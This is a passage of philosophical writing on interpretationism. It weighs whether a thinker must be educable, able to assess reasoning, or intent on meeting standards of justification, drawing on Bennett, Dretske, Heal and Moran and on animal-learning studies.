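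To test whether a creature is educable about a sign, we need to compare two histories that are as alike as possible, except that the sign has proved reliable in one and has repeatedly proved false in the other. We then present the sign again, in the same circumstances and after the same length of time. If the creature relies on the sign less after the bad record, and does so because of that record, it is educable about that sign. F is the same in both cases, but the creature's current way of forming registrations differs.

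Three simple devices show why the comparison matters. Each gets two runs of ten trials, and on every trial a light comes on beside a closed door. Opening the door uses one unit of energy, and a meal behind it provides three. The *constant* device opens the door whenever the light is on. The *timer* opens it on the first six trials and then stops, whatever has happened. The *counter* opens it until it has found nothing behind the door twice in a row. In the first run there is a meal on only the first four trials, and in the second there is a meal on every trial.

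| Device | Light misleads after trial 4 | Light stays reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 openings, 4 meals, net gain 2 | 10 openings, 10 meals, net gain 20 |
| Timer | 6 openings, 4 meals, net gain 6 | 6 openings, 6 meals, net gain 12 |
| Counter | 6 openings, 4 meals, net gain 6 | 10 openings, 10 meals, net gain 20 |

Someone who saw only the run where the light misleads couldn't tell the timer from the counter, because they do the same thing on every trial. Both seem to learn that the light has become useless. The other run, where the light stays reliable, shows that the timer would have stopped opening the door anyway. The constant device matches the counter in that run, but it keeps opening the door when the light misleads. Only the counter changes its behaviour because the light has proved unreliable.

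The counter also shows why Bennett might want inquisitiveness. A creature that never looks for information can correct its methods only when evidence happens to come its way. Suppose the meals come back on trial 11. The counter will never detect this, because it has stopped opening the door. A device that checked on every third trial after it stopped relying on the light would waste a unit of energy on trial 9, find a meal on trial 12 and start relying on the light again. By trial 20 it would have had nine meals that the counter missed.

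Bennett's objection to crediting thermostats with thoughts also applies to the counter, because a single rule about empty spaces behind doors explains the only change it ever makes. Educability counts towards thought only in a creature that already pursues goals in varied ways.

One could also insist that the counter is static, because it has a built-in rule ("ignore a light that has just failed twice") and a memory of recent failures. That description is accurate, and a similar one would fit any learner. If so, an educable creature is one that registers facts about how well its signs have served it and uses those facts when it forms further registrations. It can do this while following fixed rules of the right sort. It then differs from a frozen animal partly in what it can register.

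### How firmly does Bennett hold the condition?

On that understanding, we should expect educability to come in degrees. One creature may be able to revise its use of more signs than another, or need fewer failures before it does so. Bennett likewise said in 1983 that the difference between belief and other registration is a matter of degree, though he thought he had probably described it wrongly in the book. In 1988 he said more generally that his attempt to explain how we get from behaviour to belief had been incomplete and partly wrong, but he still thought it pointed towards something feasible.

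In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Bennett's guiding rule is that we shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by the belief that P unless the behaviour occurs in a class of sensory circumstances that we can mark off only by using the concept of P, or at least one no lower. The rule doesn't mention learning, and an animal with fixed behaviour patterns could satisfy it if it had enough ways of detecting leopards. Since Bennett states the rule only roughly, and as a limit on explanations, it needn't contradict the educability condition. But it gives ethologists no reason to check whether the animal can learn.

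Bennett doesn't think that learning is enough to make behaviour intentional. The psychologist David Premack taught chimpanzees to form sentences by arranging coloured plaques on a board, and they came to understand sentences they had never met before. Bennett accepts that this behaviour isn't hard-wired, because the chimpanzees learned it. But he doubts that it is flexible enough to count as very intentional, since they learned to match sentences to the world in a regular way.

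Cameron suggests that Bennett's condition could be widened to include other ways a pattern might change, such as creative thought and new ideas. Bennett explains "insight" in animals as a kind of learning. In his view, an animal solves a new problem by generalising from past experience across an impressively large gap, probably with the help of trial and error in imagination. If the solution did not depend on experience at all, he says, it would have to be either a miracle or a hard-wired response used for the first time. So a creature with new ideas would usually be educable anyway, and widening the condition might not add many thinkers.

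### The creature that already knows enough

Cameron worries that the condition unreasonably excludes a thinker that already knows all it needs to about its environment, or as much as it has the capacity to remember, and can achieve all its purposes with that information. Such a creature would never revise its methods, because they would always work, and it would never look for information, because it would already have all it could use.

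A defender of Bennett can reply that educability and inquisitiveness are dispositions, which a creature can have without ever using them. A sprinkler system can put out a fire even if its building never catches fire. Similarly, the creature might revise its signs if someone changed its environment so that they began to mislead it, and it might search for its food if someone hid it. An interpretationist can use this reply because Cameron already lets her consider what a subject would do in suitable counterfactual situations. The reply doesn't commit her to accepting the driver who believes that a bridge is closed and never does anything sensible with the belief, since this creature uses what it knows all the time and leaves only its ability to learn unused.

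The reply doesn't help if the creature really can't learn any more, perhaps because its memory is full. Suppose a sailor knows her coast perfectly, and at noon an illness leaves her permanently unable to change how she reads signs of wind, depth and current, but otherwise unaffected. That afternoon she steers safely home around the rocks. If belief requires being educable at the time, she stopped believing at noon that the rocks were there, although she went on avoiding them for the same reasons as before. That is very hard to accept. Bennett could say that it's enough to have been educable when she formed the belief, but then two creatures that behave alike in every possible situation might differ in what they believe, which an interpretationist can't allow.

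The sailor can still correct her mistakes. If she takes a shadow for a rock and then sees it move, she stops thinking that it's a rock. The animal that mistakes a leopard-skin coat for a leopard could do the same after a second look, even if it were frozen and the next coat would fool it too. Correcting a belief is a different ability from correcting one's way of forming beliefs. A believer plausibly needs the first, since a state that no evidence could shift wouldn't seem much like a belief. Bennett's condition requires the second, and it's much less clear why every believer should need that. Learning seems to make a creature a better thinker, and perhaps a more interesting one to interpret, but it doesn't seem to be what makes it a thinker. Cameron similarly suggests that learning and creative thought may be important extensions of the most basic notion of having a point of view.

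### Dretske on what learning explains

The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave learning a central place for a different reason. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he asks how the content of a belief, or what it is about, could help to explain a bodily movement that biology seems able to explain without mentioning content. He distinguishes a triggering cause, which explains why something happens now, from a structuring cause, which explains why that trigger has that effect. When a doorbell rings, the triggering cause is someone pressing the button, and the structuring cause is the electrician's work, which explains why the button rings a bell instead of opening the garage.

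Stich illustrates the theory with a rat in a box where pressing a bar produces food when a light is on. A perceptual state inside the rat indicates that the light is on. Training creates a connection between this state and bar-pressing, and according to Dretske, the state comes to cause bar-pressing *because* it indicates that the light is on. Indicating the light is now its function, so it represents the light. Since this representation helps to shape what the rat does, it is a belief, or at least a "proto-belief". Having a function also makes error possible, because the state can fail to perform it.

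If a rat were born with a tendency to press bars in the light, the structuring cause of its pressing would lie in the evolution of its ancestors. What the rat's own internal state indicates would have played no part in connecting that state to the movement. Dretske therefore thinks the contents of an animal's own states don't explain its purely instinctive behaviour in the way beliefs explain actions.

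Dretske's theory doesn't supply the missing argument for educability, because his condition concerns what has already happened to a creature, while Bennett's concerns what it could still do. A trained rat that lost all ability to learn would still satisfy Dretske's condition but not Bennett's, and a newborn rat that was ready to learn but had learned nothing would satisfy only Bennett's. An interpretationist also can't simply adopt Dretske's theory, because it depends on which internal state the training recruited. If an exact copy of the trained rat came into existence by chance, it would, like the original, press the bar in the light and stop when the food ran out. We could interpret the copy just as well as the original, but on Dretske's theory it would have no beliefs about the light, because its states would have acquired no functions through learning.

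### Rats, wasps and bees

Rats provide some of the clearest evidence of learning that goes beyond habit. In one experiment that Carruthers describes, rats explored a maze and found food both in a small dark room and in a large white one. The next day, experimenters took them somewhere else, fed them in a large white room and gave them shocks in a small dark one. When the rats returned to the maze a day later, they went straight to the white room and avoided the dark one. Nothing bad had happened to them in the maze's dark room, so the shocks elsewhere had changed what they expected there.

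The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues trained rats to perform different actions for different foods, then made them ill after eating one of the foods. In a later test where neither action brought any reward, the rats stopped performing the action for that food. They did this only if they had encountered the food again between the illness and the test, so they apparently had to discover that they no longer liked it. Rats also press a lever less as the connection between pressing and reward weakens. The counter does something similar with its light, but the rats adjust by degrees.

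Carruthers doesn't think that learning is what makes an animal a thinker. He says that a suite of action patterns isn't enough for a mind, whether the patterns are inborn or are habits acquired through conditioning. He also doesn't think interpretability is enough, because we can interpret even rigidly pre-programmed behaviour. He requires distinct belief and desire states with the right internal structure, and argues that ants and bees have them. An interpretationist can't accept that requirement, but she can use his examples. Western scrub jays, for instance, learn how fast different foods decay and then go first to their stores of the food that spoils sooner. They no longer treat having hidden a food some time ago as the same evidence that it is still worth fetching.

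The usual example of a creature that can't learn in this way is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres away during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre did this to one wasp about forty times, and she inspected the burrow every time. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous. The inspection looks like information-seeking, but the wasp repeats it even though she obtained the same information a moment earlier.

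In *The Sphex story*, Fred Keijzer (2013) reviewed the studies from Fabre's up to 1985 and found that the results had always been mixed and that endless repetition isn't standard. Some of Fabre's wasps skipped the inspection after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. They may have learned that the inspection was unnecessary or, like the timer, they may have stopped for some reason unconnected with what they had found. Either way, the story is poor evidence that digger wasps in general are frozen.

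Honeybees used to look like a better case. A forager dances to tell the others where food is. Bennett explains that the angle between the axis of her dance and the direction of gravity matches the angle between the line to the food and the line to the sun. He took the natural signals of animals to be fairly hard-wired. Dong, Lin, Nieh and colleagues (2023), in *Social signal learning of the waggle dance in honey bees*, tested whether bees have to learn part of this dance. They set up colonies of young bees with no experienced dancers to follow. These bees' first dances were more disordered than normal, had larger errors in the angle and gave the wrong distance. The first dances of bees that could follow other dancers had none of these problems.

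The bees without teachers signalled angles more accurately as they gained experience, but they kept signalling distance wrongly for the rest of their lives. They might have improved at angles by responding to their own mistakes, or the improvement might have come with practice or age whatever the results. The comparison with the timer shows that improvement alone can't settle which. Early experience shapes the distance signal, so the signal comes from learning, as Dretske requires. But because later experience doesn't correct it, an adult bee is no more educable in signalling distance than Bennett's frozen animals.

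## Heal on taking part in the assessment of reasoning

In *Mind, Reason and Imagination*, Heal (2003) treats having the idea that one is reasoning, and could have reasoned better, as central to rationality. An educable creature can stop relying on a sign that has misled it without having this idea. Judging by the page numbers Cameron gives, Heal's account is in "What Are Psychological Concepts For?", the essay that opens the last part of the book.

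### What a rational being can do

According to Heal, a rational being grasps the general notion that some steps from one thought to another are better than others. Knowing a few particular dangers isn't enough. A gardener who has learned not to trust the forecast for next weekend has this notion only if she can also see that people may go wrong in drawing conclusions about other things, such as why a neighbour hasn't called. She doesn't need a theory of reasoning or a technical word for it.

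A rational being shows that it has this notion by taking an effective part in a practice of questioning and assessing reasoning. People do this when they ask each other "How do you know?", offer a reason, notice that it doesn't support the conclusion, and look for a better one. Their part has to be effective because someone could pick up the habit of saying "that doesn't follow" without ever saying it at the right moment.

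Heal adds that each thinker has her own *inferential outlook*. It shows in the steps she takes, the examples she would give of good and bad reasoning, and any explicit theories she has about reasoning. Cameron thinks this looks much like Cherniak's feasibility ordering and the patterns that her own interpreter looks for. But a feasibility ordering only ranks steps by how hard a thinker finds them, while an outlook includes what she thinks of them. Someone may find it very easy to judge strangers by their accents and still regard this as bad reasoning.

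An outlook can change, since people who assess reasoning sometimes discover that their own reasoning was poor. Heal says that if we credit someone with the ability to take part effectively in this assessment, we in effect credit her with "a capacity for coming to know at least something about this realm of norms".

### A capacity that has to show itself

Heal calls rationality "a capacity, rather than a particular achievement", meaning that it doesn't consist in any fixed list of successes, such as drawing half of the useful inferences. Cameron explains that this doesn't imply a driver can believe a bridge is closed without ever doing anything sensible with the belief. A rational being must already have the idea of better and worse steps, show this by making a certain kind of progress, and have an outlook that shows in what it does.

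That lets her avoid the problem she raised for Cherniak, that we expect far more from a professor than from a three-year-old. The two could share a capacity that the professor has developed much further, though it remains open whether three-year-olds have the capacity at all.

As Cameron reads Heal, her demand for progress means that a pattern must develop over time to involve thought. This faces the same difficulty as Bennett's condition. Suppose the sailor's illness had fixed all her ways of reasoning, not only how she reads wind and water. She could still tell a passenger why the dark patch ahead means rocks, and if he argued badly that it was only weed, she could point out the flaw in his argument. It would be odd to deny that she was assessing reasoning just because this would never alter her own habits. Heal's condition is more plausible if getting a particular question right through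 discussion counts as progress, even when the discussion doesn't lastingly change anyone's outlook.

### Two people and one bad inference

Suppose Ruth and Sam know that every surgeon at a certain hospital wears green. They see a man in green and both conclude that he must be a surgeon. As it happens, he is. A friend then points out that every cat is a mammal, and that Ruth and Sam are mammals but not cats.

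Ruth sees what the friend means. She says porters might wear green too, so the colour only makes it more likely that the man is a surgeon. A week later she gets an email with her bank's logo. She knows all the bank's emails have that logo, but she doesn't conclude that this one must be from the bank. Sam agrees that he isn't a cat, but he can't see what cats have to do with hospitals, and he trusts the email.

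The man really was a surgeon, so nothing had gone wrong when the friend spoke up. Sam's method may even have a good record. If 20 surgeons and 5 porters wear green, and he is equally likely to meet any of them, he will be right four times out of five. Learning from failed predictions would therefore give him little reason to change his method. Ruth can agree that someone in green is probably a surgeon and still say that the colour doesn't prove it.

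Now suppose that the hospital gives its 75 nurses green uniforms as well, so that Sam is right only one time in five. After a few mistakes he stops relying on the colour. This shows that he is educable, but he has learned only about clothes at one hospital, and he may go on trusting logos. Ruth can give up the inference as soon as she hears about the new uniforms. If she reasons well from good evidence and turns out to be wrong through bad luck, she can also conclude that her reasoning was fine, even though failed predictions alone might discourage that conclusion.

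Ruth may simply have learned to distrust uniforms and logos. We could test this by giving her a similar but valid argument: everyone in green is a surgeon, this man is in green, so he is a surgeon. She should accept it if she believes the premises. She might still have memorised a rule about the word "every", so we could see whether she notices a different kind of fault, such as relying on a witness who has a reason to lie. The more varied the faults she can find and correct, the better the evidence that she has a general notion of good and bad reasoning.

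### Why there is no compulsory norm

Sam may still be rational. He may be hopeless with this kind of argument but very good at spotting unreliable witnesses. According to Cameron, Heal rejects the idea that a being must obey any particular norm to be rational, and Cameron agrees with her.

Heal's draft paper *Mind and Value* shows how hard it would be even to write down a suitable norm. Heal considers the rule that someone who believes *p* ought to believe whatever follows from *p*. No finite thinker could obey that rule, so we could limit it to a conclusion *q* that the person is interested in and knows to follow from *p*. But she may have strong evidence that *q* is false, in which case she should perhaps give up *p* instead. Heal therefore adds the condition that the person has no further evidence about *q*.

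Even that version faces a problem, raised by the philosopher John Broome. Suppose someone believes *p* when she ought not to. Since *p* follows from *p*, the rule seems to make *p* something she ought to believe. Heal replies by separating the situation before the mistake from the situation after it. A walker who stupidly set out in new boots ought to have worn her old ones, but that doesn't settle what she should do about her blister now. Similarly, someone who has formed a bad belief must now choose between keeping it and reconsidering it. She can't see the mistake, and if she constantly reconsidered everything, she would never make progress. Heal concludes that she should keep the belief until something new prompts her to look again.

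Many rational people have never thought of this rule or its exceptions. Banner, in a doctoral thesis on Davidson's theory of interpretation, similarly argues that the norms of belief emerge from shared practice, so they can constrain what people think even if no one has codified them. Cameron suggests that ideal rules of reasoning belong to a practice of discussing and evaluating reasoning, and that they are the rules we think it would be best to follow if we could do so without losing something more valuable. This explains why Sam's inference is a mistake even though he can make it and still be rational.

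Heal later moved further from the idea of a single standard. In *'Back to the rough ground!' Wittgensteinian reflections on rationality and reason* (2007), she says that we need notions of reason because people can discuss things and persuade each other. Since they do this in very different ways, she expects these notions to come in many versions, shaped by history and culture. In *Wittgenstein and Reason*, a review of the collection that includes the paper, Hutto reports that Heal doubts whether perfect rationality makes sense. It would require a thinker to make all her presuppositions explicit and assess them, but Heal doubts that anyone has a determinate set of beliefs and desires to start from. She recommends looking at what makes someone an impressive partner in conversation, which differs from one setting to another.

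This creates some tension with the idea that a reasoner comes to *know* something about norms. If the standards are just whatever impresses people locally, a newcomer who learns them has learned only local customs. But Ruth's friend objected by giving an argument of the same form with true premises and a false conclusion, which would be a good objection whatever the local customs. Heal's view seems most defensible if cultures can differ in which kinds of reasoning they value and practise, while some criticisms hold whatever they value.

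### What interpretation is for

Heal's account of rationality goes with a view about why people interpret each other. In Dennett's theory, people treat something as having beliefs for the same reasons they study its physics, which are to predict, explain and control it. Heal thinks this theory overlooks or distorts much of what people do together. She picks out two kinds of interaction as especially important, though not the only ones.

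One way to take part in assessing reasoning is to consider a question together. Suppose two friends want to cross a frozen lake. One thinks the ice will hold because it has been cold all week, and the other remembers that a stream flows into the lake at this spot. If she only wanted to predict whether he would step onto the ice, knowing what he believed would be enough. But they are trying to find out whether the ice is safe, so she wants to know his reasons in case they are good ones, and she tells him hers. This exchange makes sense only if each takes the other to be responsive to norms of reasoning.

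*Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (Heal 1994) helps to explain how the two activities are connected. It describes a view on which knowing about bank rates is as separate from knowing about people's thoughts about bank rates as it is from knowing about babies. On that view, someone could predict other people's thoughts by experimenting on a spare mind, much as she might predict a friend's pulse after three flights of stairs by experimenting on a spare heart. Heal argues that this would just be another way of having a theory. She prefers the view that the ability to think about thoughts extends the ability to think about their subject matter. In *Understanding Other Minds from the Inside* (2000), she explores the related suggestion that we understand other people by rethinking their thoughts and re-creating their reasoning in imagination. If she is right, the woman at the lake can't follow her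 friend's thinking about the ice without thinking about the ice herself, so she is already partly engaged in answering his question.

The other kind of interaction is dealing with disagreement and excuse. If the friend turns out to be wrong, the woman may look for an explanation that shows he was still exercising rationality when he made the mistake. Perhaps he was relying on a map that left out the stream. That excuses him in a way that "he'd been drinking" would not, although either explanation might help her predict what he will do next. If the mistake came from the map, she can go on treating him as someone whose judgement is worth having, and they can correct the map together.

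Heal sums up the contrast by saying, "Other people are not devices which we try to operate". A defender of Dennett could answer that all of this is still prediction and control. The woman wants to control whether she drowns, and talking to her friend helps. Cameron compares this answer to the claim that everyone always acts selfishly. With enough ingenuity we can redescribe any generous act as selfish, but the redescription either adds needless complications or makes the claim empty. The comparison seems right about purposes. People have to predict each other to talk, but that doesn't make prediction the purpose of conversation, any more than needing to breathe makes breathing its purpose.

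It is less clear that the purposes of interpretation support Heal's condition on rationality. Doctors diagnose diseases largely to treat them, but they can still correctly diagnose a disease that is untreatable. Similarly, we might interpret each other mainly to reason together, and still correctly interpret a creature that can't join in.

Cameron notices that both of Heal's examples fit language users best, and she proposes a broader purpose for interpretation. The interpreter takes up the subject's point of view, to varying degrees, so that new interactions, projects and relationships become possible. The words we use for an animal's thoughts get their meaning from our own lives, so they imply more than we want them to, but they may still capture something important. Someone who sees that a dog is afraid of the stairs can reassure it and form a relationship with it that she couldn't have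 with a machine she was only trying to operate. On this broader view, being able to discuss reasons makes much richer relationships possible, but interpretation can be worthwhile without it.

### Does the account describe only mature reasoners?

Someone who can do everything Heal describes is obviously a thinker, but her description may fit educated adults and leave out many other thinkers. Cameron raises this worry herself, mainly because only language users seem able to take part in the practice.

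Assessing reasoning is more ordinary than part of the worry assumes. A child who says "You can't know that, you weren't there" is doing it. Heal also doesn't expect anyone to assess every step. In *Mind and Value* she recommends reviewing one's beliefs periodically and being sensitive to clues that something needs another look. Even this modest requirement excludes babies and most or all animals.

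In the same draft, Heal doesn't seem to want to deny that they have minds. She describes minded creatures as ones to which things matter. Things can go well or badly from her cat's point of view, depending on whether the cat is healthy, well fed and has somewhere warm to sleep. From a creature's own point of view, it ought to do whatever within its power would best promote what matters to it. None of this requires explicit reasoning. Heal reserves the word "agent" for beings that reason explicitly and grasp the notions of truth, belief and intention. She imagines creatures whose pleasant lives are ruined once they learn to reason, because reasoning only makes them better at being greedy and aggressive. The story makes sense only if things could go well from their point of view before they learned to reason.

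If wanting to be warm is about something, it counts as a thought in the broad sense used here. So Heal's account works better as a description of agents than as a condition on all thinkers. Cameron says an interpretationist could make it such a condition by requiring that a being be interpretable as having the idea of better and worse steps in reasoning, but she doesn't insist on this herself.

Hurley gives another reason not to insist on it. She argues that even if a creature needs concepts to have reasons for belief, it may not need them to have reasons for action, because practical rationality isn't just theoretical rationality applied to practical subjects. Her example elsewhere is a monkey that can reason about rank but not about food. If one monkey outranks a second and the second outranks a third, it can work out that the first outranks the third. But it can't make the same kind of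 inference about how much fruit different trees have. Since it can't carry a good inference over to a new subject, it doesn't have a general notion of good inference. It may still have a reason to avoid annoying a high-ranking rival, and act on that reason.

### Does assessing reasons presuppose thought?

A being can ask whether some evidence supports a conclusion only if it already has thoughts about both. So it seems circular to say that having thoughts consists partly in being able to assess reasons. This view may also lead to a regress, because assessing an inference takes further inferences, which would seem to need assessing as well.

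The regress is the easier problem. It would arise if every step had to pass an assessment before it could count as reasoning, but Heal requires only the capacity to assess a step when a question about it comes up. Ruth can rely on some inferences while she examines another, and examine those later if she has to.

As for the circle, concepts that depend on each other can still help explain each other. Nobody can buy anything unless somebody sells it, so an explanation of either buying or selling has to mention the other. Someone unfamiliar with markets can still learn a lot from hearing that one person hands over goods, the other hands over money, and each then owns what the other gave up. Belief and meaning depend on each other in a similar way for Davidson's interpreter.

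An explanation like this is informative only if it also connects the concepts with something we can recognise independently. The stranger can see goods and money change hands. Heal's account has such connections too, since we can observe whether someone drops an argument after hearing a counterexample and avoids the same mistake on a new subject. The circularity would matter more to someone who, unlike an interpretationist, wanted to define thought without mental terms.

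Heal's view leaves open how anyone starts to think. If a child can't have thoughts until she can assess them, and can't assess them until she has some, it seems she must acquire both abilities at once. This could happen gradually, with crude thoughts and crude assessments developing together. A simpler explanation is that the child first has wants and beliefs that she can't assess, and later learns to assess them. But this explanation implies that a being can have thoughts before it can take part in the practice Heal describes.

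## Moran on justification from the agent's own standpoint

People often hold themselves to standards of reasoning without discussing them with anyone, as when they check a sum alone. As Cameron describes Moran's condition, a thinker must intend to meet such standards. Moran approaches this in his 1994 essay through how people speak about their own beliefs.

### Predicting a belief and making up one's mind

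Ines identifies mushrooms for a local club. Her brother Omar has kept a record of the last 40 doubtful ones, 36 of which she decided were poisonous. Today somebody brings in another. Omar hasn't seen it, but he predicts that Ines will soon believe it's poisonous, and he can reasonably be about 90 per cent confident.

Ines could read Omar's record and make the same prediction about herself, but that wouldn't tell her whether the mushroom is poisonous. Suppose a laboratory tested all 40 mushrooms and found that only 20 were poisonous. Going by the two records alone, it's 90 per cent likely that she'll think the new mushroom is poisonous and only 50 per cent likely that it is. To decide what to believe, she has to look at the gills and take a spore print. She might still use Omar's record as a sign that she's too cautious, but then she'd be using it to weigh the evidence.

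In his later book *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Moran discusses this under the name of transparency. Ines can normally answer "Do I believe that the mushroom is poisonous?" by considering whether it *is* poisonous. Omar can't find out what she believes in the same way, because she may be wrong about the mushroom. In *The Philosophical Imagination*, a review of the 2017 collection that reprints the 1994 essay, Hutto explains that Moran thinks transparency is possible only because people actively help determine what they believe. Moran doesn't mean that they can believe whatever they like. Ines can't decide that the mushroom is harmless just because she's hungry.

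### The argument from "I believe"

Moran agrees with Davidson and Dennett that we ascribe attitudes to people by making rational sense of them, which he sees as the core truth in their view. He challenges the assumption, known as the "theory-theory", that this is part of a theory for explaining behaviour. On a simple version of the theory-theory, "belief" gets its meaning from its place in a theory, much as "electron" does.

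If Omar says of a mushroom, "Ines believes it's poisonous", and Ines says, "I don't believe it's poisonous", they contradict each other. They could only do so if "believe" is *univocal*, meaning the same in both sentences. But they use the word quite differently. Omar needs evidence about Ines, while Ines normally needs evidence about the mushroom. Omar can also sensibly say, "It's harmless, but Ines doesn't believe it is". It would be very odd for Ines to say, "It's harmless, but I don't believe it is", even though both halves could be true.

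With the steps filled in, the argument against the theory-theory goes roughly like this:

1. "Believe" has the same meaning in "I believe" and "she believes".
2. According to the theory-theory, that meaning comes from the word's role in explaining and predicting behaviour.
3. So when Ines says "I believe it's poisonous", she is applying the theory to one more person, who happens to be herself.
4. But she usually isn't explaining or predicting anything she does. She is giving her view of the mushroom after considering the evidence.
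5. So the word's role in explaining behaviour can't be all that gives it its sense.

It matters that the difference in step 4 is more than a difference in how Ines and Omar find things out. I can tell that my legs are crossed without looking, and you have to look, but that isn't evidence against any theory about legs. If the difference between Ines and Omar were only of this kind, a theory-theorist could explain it by saying that Ines has a fast and accurate way of detecting her own beliefs.

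Even if Omar had a perfect scanner that detected her beliefs as quickly and accurately as she can, he couldn't make up her mind for her by thinking about mushrooms. McGeer traces a person's authority about her own mind to her ability to shape it, not to any special accuracy. She has "maker's knowledge" because she makes it true that she has the attitudes she claims. *Expressing First-Person Authority* uses the same ability to explain why others normally take her word for it. When she says what she believes, she expresses her authority to determine it.

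A theory-theorist could accept all this and might add to the theory that people with beliefs weigh evidence and then report what they have concluded. That seems a fair description of Ines, but she isn't using a theory about people when she weighs the evidence. Moran's complaint, as Hutto puts it, is that the theory-theory conflates theoretical and deliberative activity. The argument works against the claim that talk of beliefs is *only* a theory of behaviour, but it is compatible with Omar using something like a theory when he talks about his sister.

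Moran thinks the differences between the two uses follow naturally from the rationalising view itself. If people hold beliefs for reasons, someone has to consider those reasons, and for Ines's beliefs that person is Ines. Omar has to work out how she assessed them. He could do this by re-creating her reasoning in imagination, as Heal suggests. Moran concludes that this approach, called simulation theory, conflicts with the rationalising view less than it appears to.

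### Whose justification?

Cameron quotes Moran's claim that an interpreter who invokes rationality commits herself to "justification from the standpoint of the agent and his thought". Moran contrasts this with justification from the explainers' standpoint.

Omar's record justifies his prediction that Ines will think the mushroom is poisonous, but it isn't her reason for thinking so. *The Normativity of Intentionality* finds a similar distinction in Davidson, who claims that we can assess thoughts and actions as justified, valid or appropriate. This places the normative element in the thoughts an interpreter attributes, not in the act of attributing them.

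More specifically, Moran means justification from the agent's own standpoint. An expert might say that Ines's belief is justified by the shape of the spores, which she has never examined. Her own reason is that the gills are white, and she takes white gills to be a sign of danger. To explain her belief by showing that it's rational, we have to mention the gills, even if they are rather poor evidence. The expert's reason might show that she is right, but it played no part in her thinking.

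In *The Space of Reasons as Self-Consciousness*, Marcus compares a fragile glass, an alarm clock and a person. If the glass doesn't break when dropped, that's surprising, but nothing has gone wrong with it. If the alarm clock doesn't ring at the set time, something has gone wrong, because alarm clocks are supposed to ring. This standard comes from the clock's maker, and the clock has no understanding of it. A person who believes something false fails by a standard that she understands and accepts herself. Marcus thinks the human capacity for knowledge gets its standard from this understanding.

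This is close to Cameron's version of Moran's condition, but the passage she quotes describes what an interpreter has to take into account and doesn't mention an intention. Someone could accept it and still say that a dog has reasons, such as the smell of food in the kitchen, without intending to conform to any norms. To rule that out, Moran would also need the most disputable part of the view, the claim that nothing can be a reason *for* a creature unless the creature means to be guided by good reasons.

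### Can an observer ascribe the intention?

Cameron thinks an interpretationist could adopt the condition by requiring that a thinker's behaviour let us attribute this intention to it. Ines's behaviour meets this requirement. She remembers that she forgot the spore print and goes back to take it, although she's tired and nobody would have known. She notices that she was less strict with a mushroom she hoped to eat, so she looks at it again.

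Even the sailor who can no longer learn might double-check her position because she wants to get it right, but the sea animal with three inborn ways of escaping never shows any sign of trying to avoid mistakes.

Describing a standpoint isn't the same as having it, but that gives little reason to deny that Omar can capture Ines's standpoint by ascribing an intention to her from outside. A description of a promise can be complete even though describing a promise isn't the same as making one.

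A better objection is that someone could intend to conform to a norm but carry out that intention in the wrong way. Suppose Omar's record worries Ines so much that she resolves to call exactly half of the doubtful mushrooms poisonous, to match the laboratory's results, and does so by calling every second one harmless. Her verdicts meet a sensible-sounding standard, as she intended. But on average she will be wrong about half of the mushrooms, and she has no reason to think that any particular one is safe. She is managing her own verdicts as Omar might if he were in charge of her.

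So the interpretationist should require that the subject not only have an intention that mentions norms but also carry it out *by* considering what is true and what supports it. An observer can often tell whether she does this. Marcus compares two men who say "I think my brother is a loser". The first has carefully considered how his brother ended up in prison. The second says it because someone has pointed out how badly he treats his brother. Marcus says that only the first man is speaking his mind about his brother, while the second is reporting a belief he has discovered in himself.

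If we ask the two men why they think so, the first will talk about his brother and the second about himself. If the brother turns out to have been innocent, the first man may well change his mind. The second will have learned nothing about how he treats his brother, so he has no new reason to withdraw his report. An interpretationist can use these differences in behaviour.

The example also shows why the condition shouldn't apply to every belief separately. The second man may really believe that his brother is a loser, even though he can't currently defend this belief or reason from it. Marcus thinks that people who repress a belief still have the ability to speak from it, but that something blocks it. Moran's condition is more plausible if it requires a thinker to hold herself to standards in general, while allowing that some of her beliefs escape her control.

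Smith (2006), in *Davidson, Interpretation and First-Person Constraints on Meaning*, raises the related worry that an interpreter's theory of a speaker's language might give a justifiable reading of her sounds but conflict with what she takes herself to mean. The interpretationist can reply that what Ines says about her own meaning and reasons is more behaviour for Omar to interpret. If his account contradicts hers, he needs to explain why she is wrong, perhaps by appealing to self-deception. Jackman, in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, similarly argues that being charitable to others reflects a commitment to capturing their own point of view, starting from the outside.

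Cameron's proposal therefore seems to work as a claim about who counts as a thinker, but it doesn't show that an interpreter could rely on observation alone. If Omar had never considered whether anything was true, and had only ever forecast what people would do, it's hard to see how he could understand what he was ascribing to Ines. Moran's point about deliberation applies to him too. Cameron can accept this, since her interpreter tries to see things from the subject's point of view.

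### The regress objection

An intention is about something, so it's a thought. If a creature must intend to conform to norms before it can think, it needs a thought before it can have any thoughts.

Acting on the intention also seems to take reasoning. Suppose Ines believes that the mushroom has white gills, and that if it has white gills, it's poisonous. To conclude that it's poisonous by carrying out her intention, it seems she would have to think, "I intend to believe what my evidence supports. My evidence supports that the mushroom is poisonous. So I'll believe that it's poisonous." But this is a second inference, and if she has to intend that one to be good as well, she needs a third, and so on. If she can't finish any inference until she has finished another, she'll never conclude that the mushroom is poisonous.

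Heal avoids a similar regress by requiring only the *ability* to assess reasoning. Moran's condition, as Cameron describes it, is harder to defend this way because it requires the thinker to actually have the intention.

One reply is that an intention can guide an activity without a separate decision about each part. Someone who intends to cycle to work doesn't reason her way to every push of the pedals. According to another of Moran's essays, which Hutto quotes, a person knows what he is doing "in virtue of doing it intentionally", not because of any thoughts he is having at the time. Similarly, Ines could be trying to reason well while thinking only about the mushroom.

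For this to work, Ines must make some inferences without deriving them from her intention. The rule that takes her from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*" to *q* is a good candidate. Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, consider the idea that justifications must end somewhere, plausibly at a basic rule like this one. They are asking a different question, what justifies us in using the rule, but the idea is useful here too. Ines's intention can show in how she responds when an inference goes wrong, even if it doesn't produce every inference she makes.

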